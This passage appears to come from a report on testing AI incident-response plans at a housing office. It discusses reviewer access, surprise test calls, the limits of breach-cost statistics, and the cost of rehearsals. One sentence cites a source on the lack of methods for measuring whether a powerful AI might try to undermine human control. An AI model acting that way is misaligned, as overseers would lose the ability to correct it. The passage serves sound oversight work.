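
More access won't settle everything. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, and that companies don't make standardised claims an auditor could confirm or refute. The housing office's claim that "the duty officer can hold refusals within 30 minutes" is easier to check, since anyone can test it with a telephone and a watch.

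The office could borrow three conditions for its own reviewer. First, the reviewer sees the claims log and the incident log as well as the plan. Second, the reviewer may call the duty phone one evening without warning and report an invented fault. Third, the office may correct facts and remove personal details from the review but not change its conclusions, and the reviewer may say that something is missing.

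### Does testing reduce harm?

The direct evidence that testing a plan helps is weak. A much-quoted comparison in computer security comes from IBM's 2022 survey of 550 organisations that had suffered data breaches. Those with an incident response team and a regularly tested plan reported an average cost of $3.26 million per breach, against $5.92 million for those with neither. The comparison doesn't show how much of this 45% difference testing caused, because organisations that rehearse also tend to have more money, better monitoring and more staff. Nor does it separate the effect of testing from that of having a team. The figures also measure the organisations' costs, which may have little to do with the harm to the people whose data leaked.

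There is less evidence on AI incidents. Popchanovska and colleagues catalogued thousands of public responses but did not try to measure whether they reduced harm, and Brennen gives no before-and-after results for In-Q-Tel's exercises.

A proper trial of rehearsals would be difficult but possible. Suppose 40 housing offices each had one serious AI incident every four years. If half of them rehearsed, each group would have about five incidents a year, far too few to detect anything but a very large effect. Researchers could instead pick 20 offices at random to rehearse, then call all 40 duty phones six months later, report the same invented fault and time the responses. This would give them 40 measurements within a week, but they would still have to assume that people who respond quickly to a test call also respond quickly to a real one.

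Until someone does this, the case for testing rests on arithmetic and common sense. The two-hour exercise takes 16 hours of staff time, not counting preparation. If it cut a day from the decision in the payslip case, it would spare 60 households a wrong refusal, but staff put the chance of such a fault getting past their tests at only 2.5–10% a year. The exercise would therefore take between three and eleven hours for each wrong refusal prevented, compared with about two hours for holding refusals after an alarm. That makes an annual exercise hard to justify by this fault alone. It has to help with other incidents too, which is a good reason to change the scenario every time.
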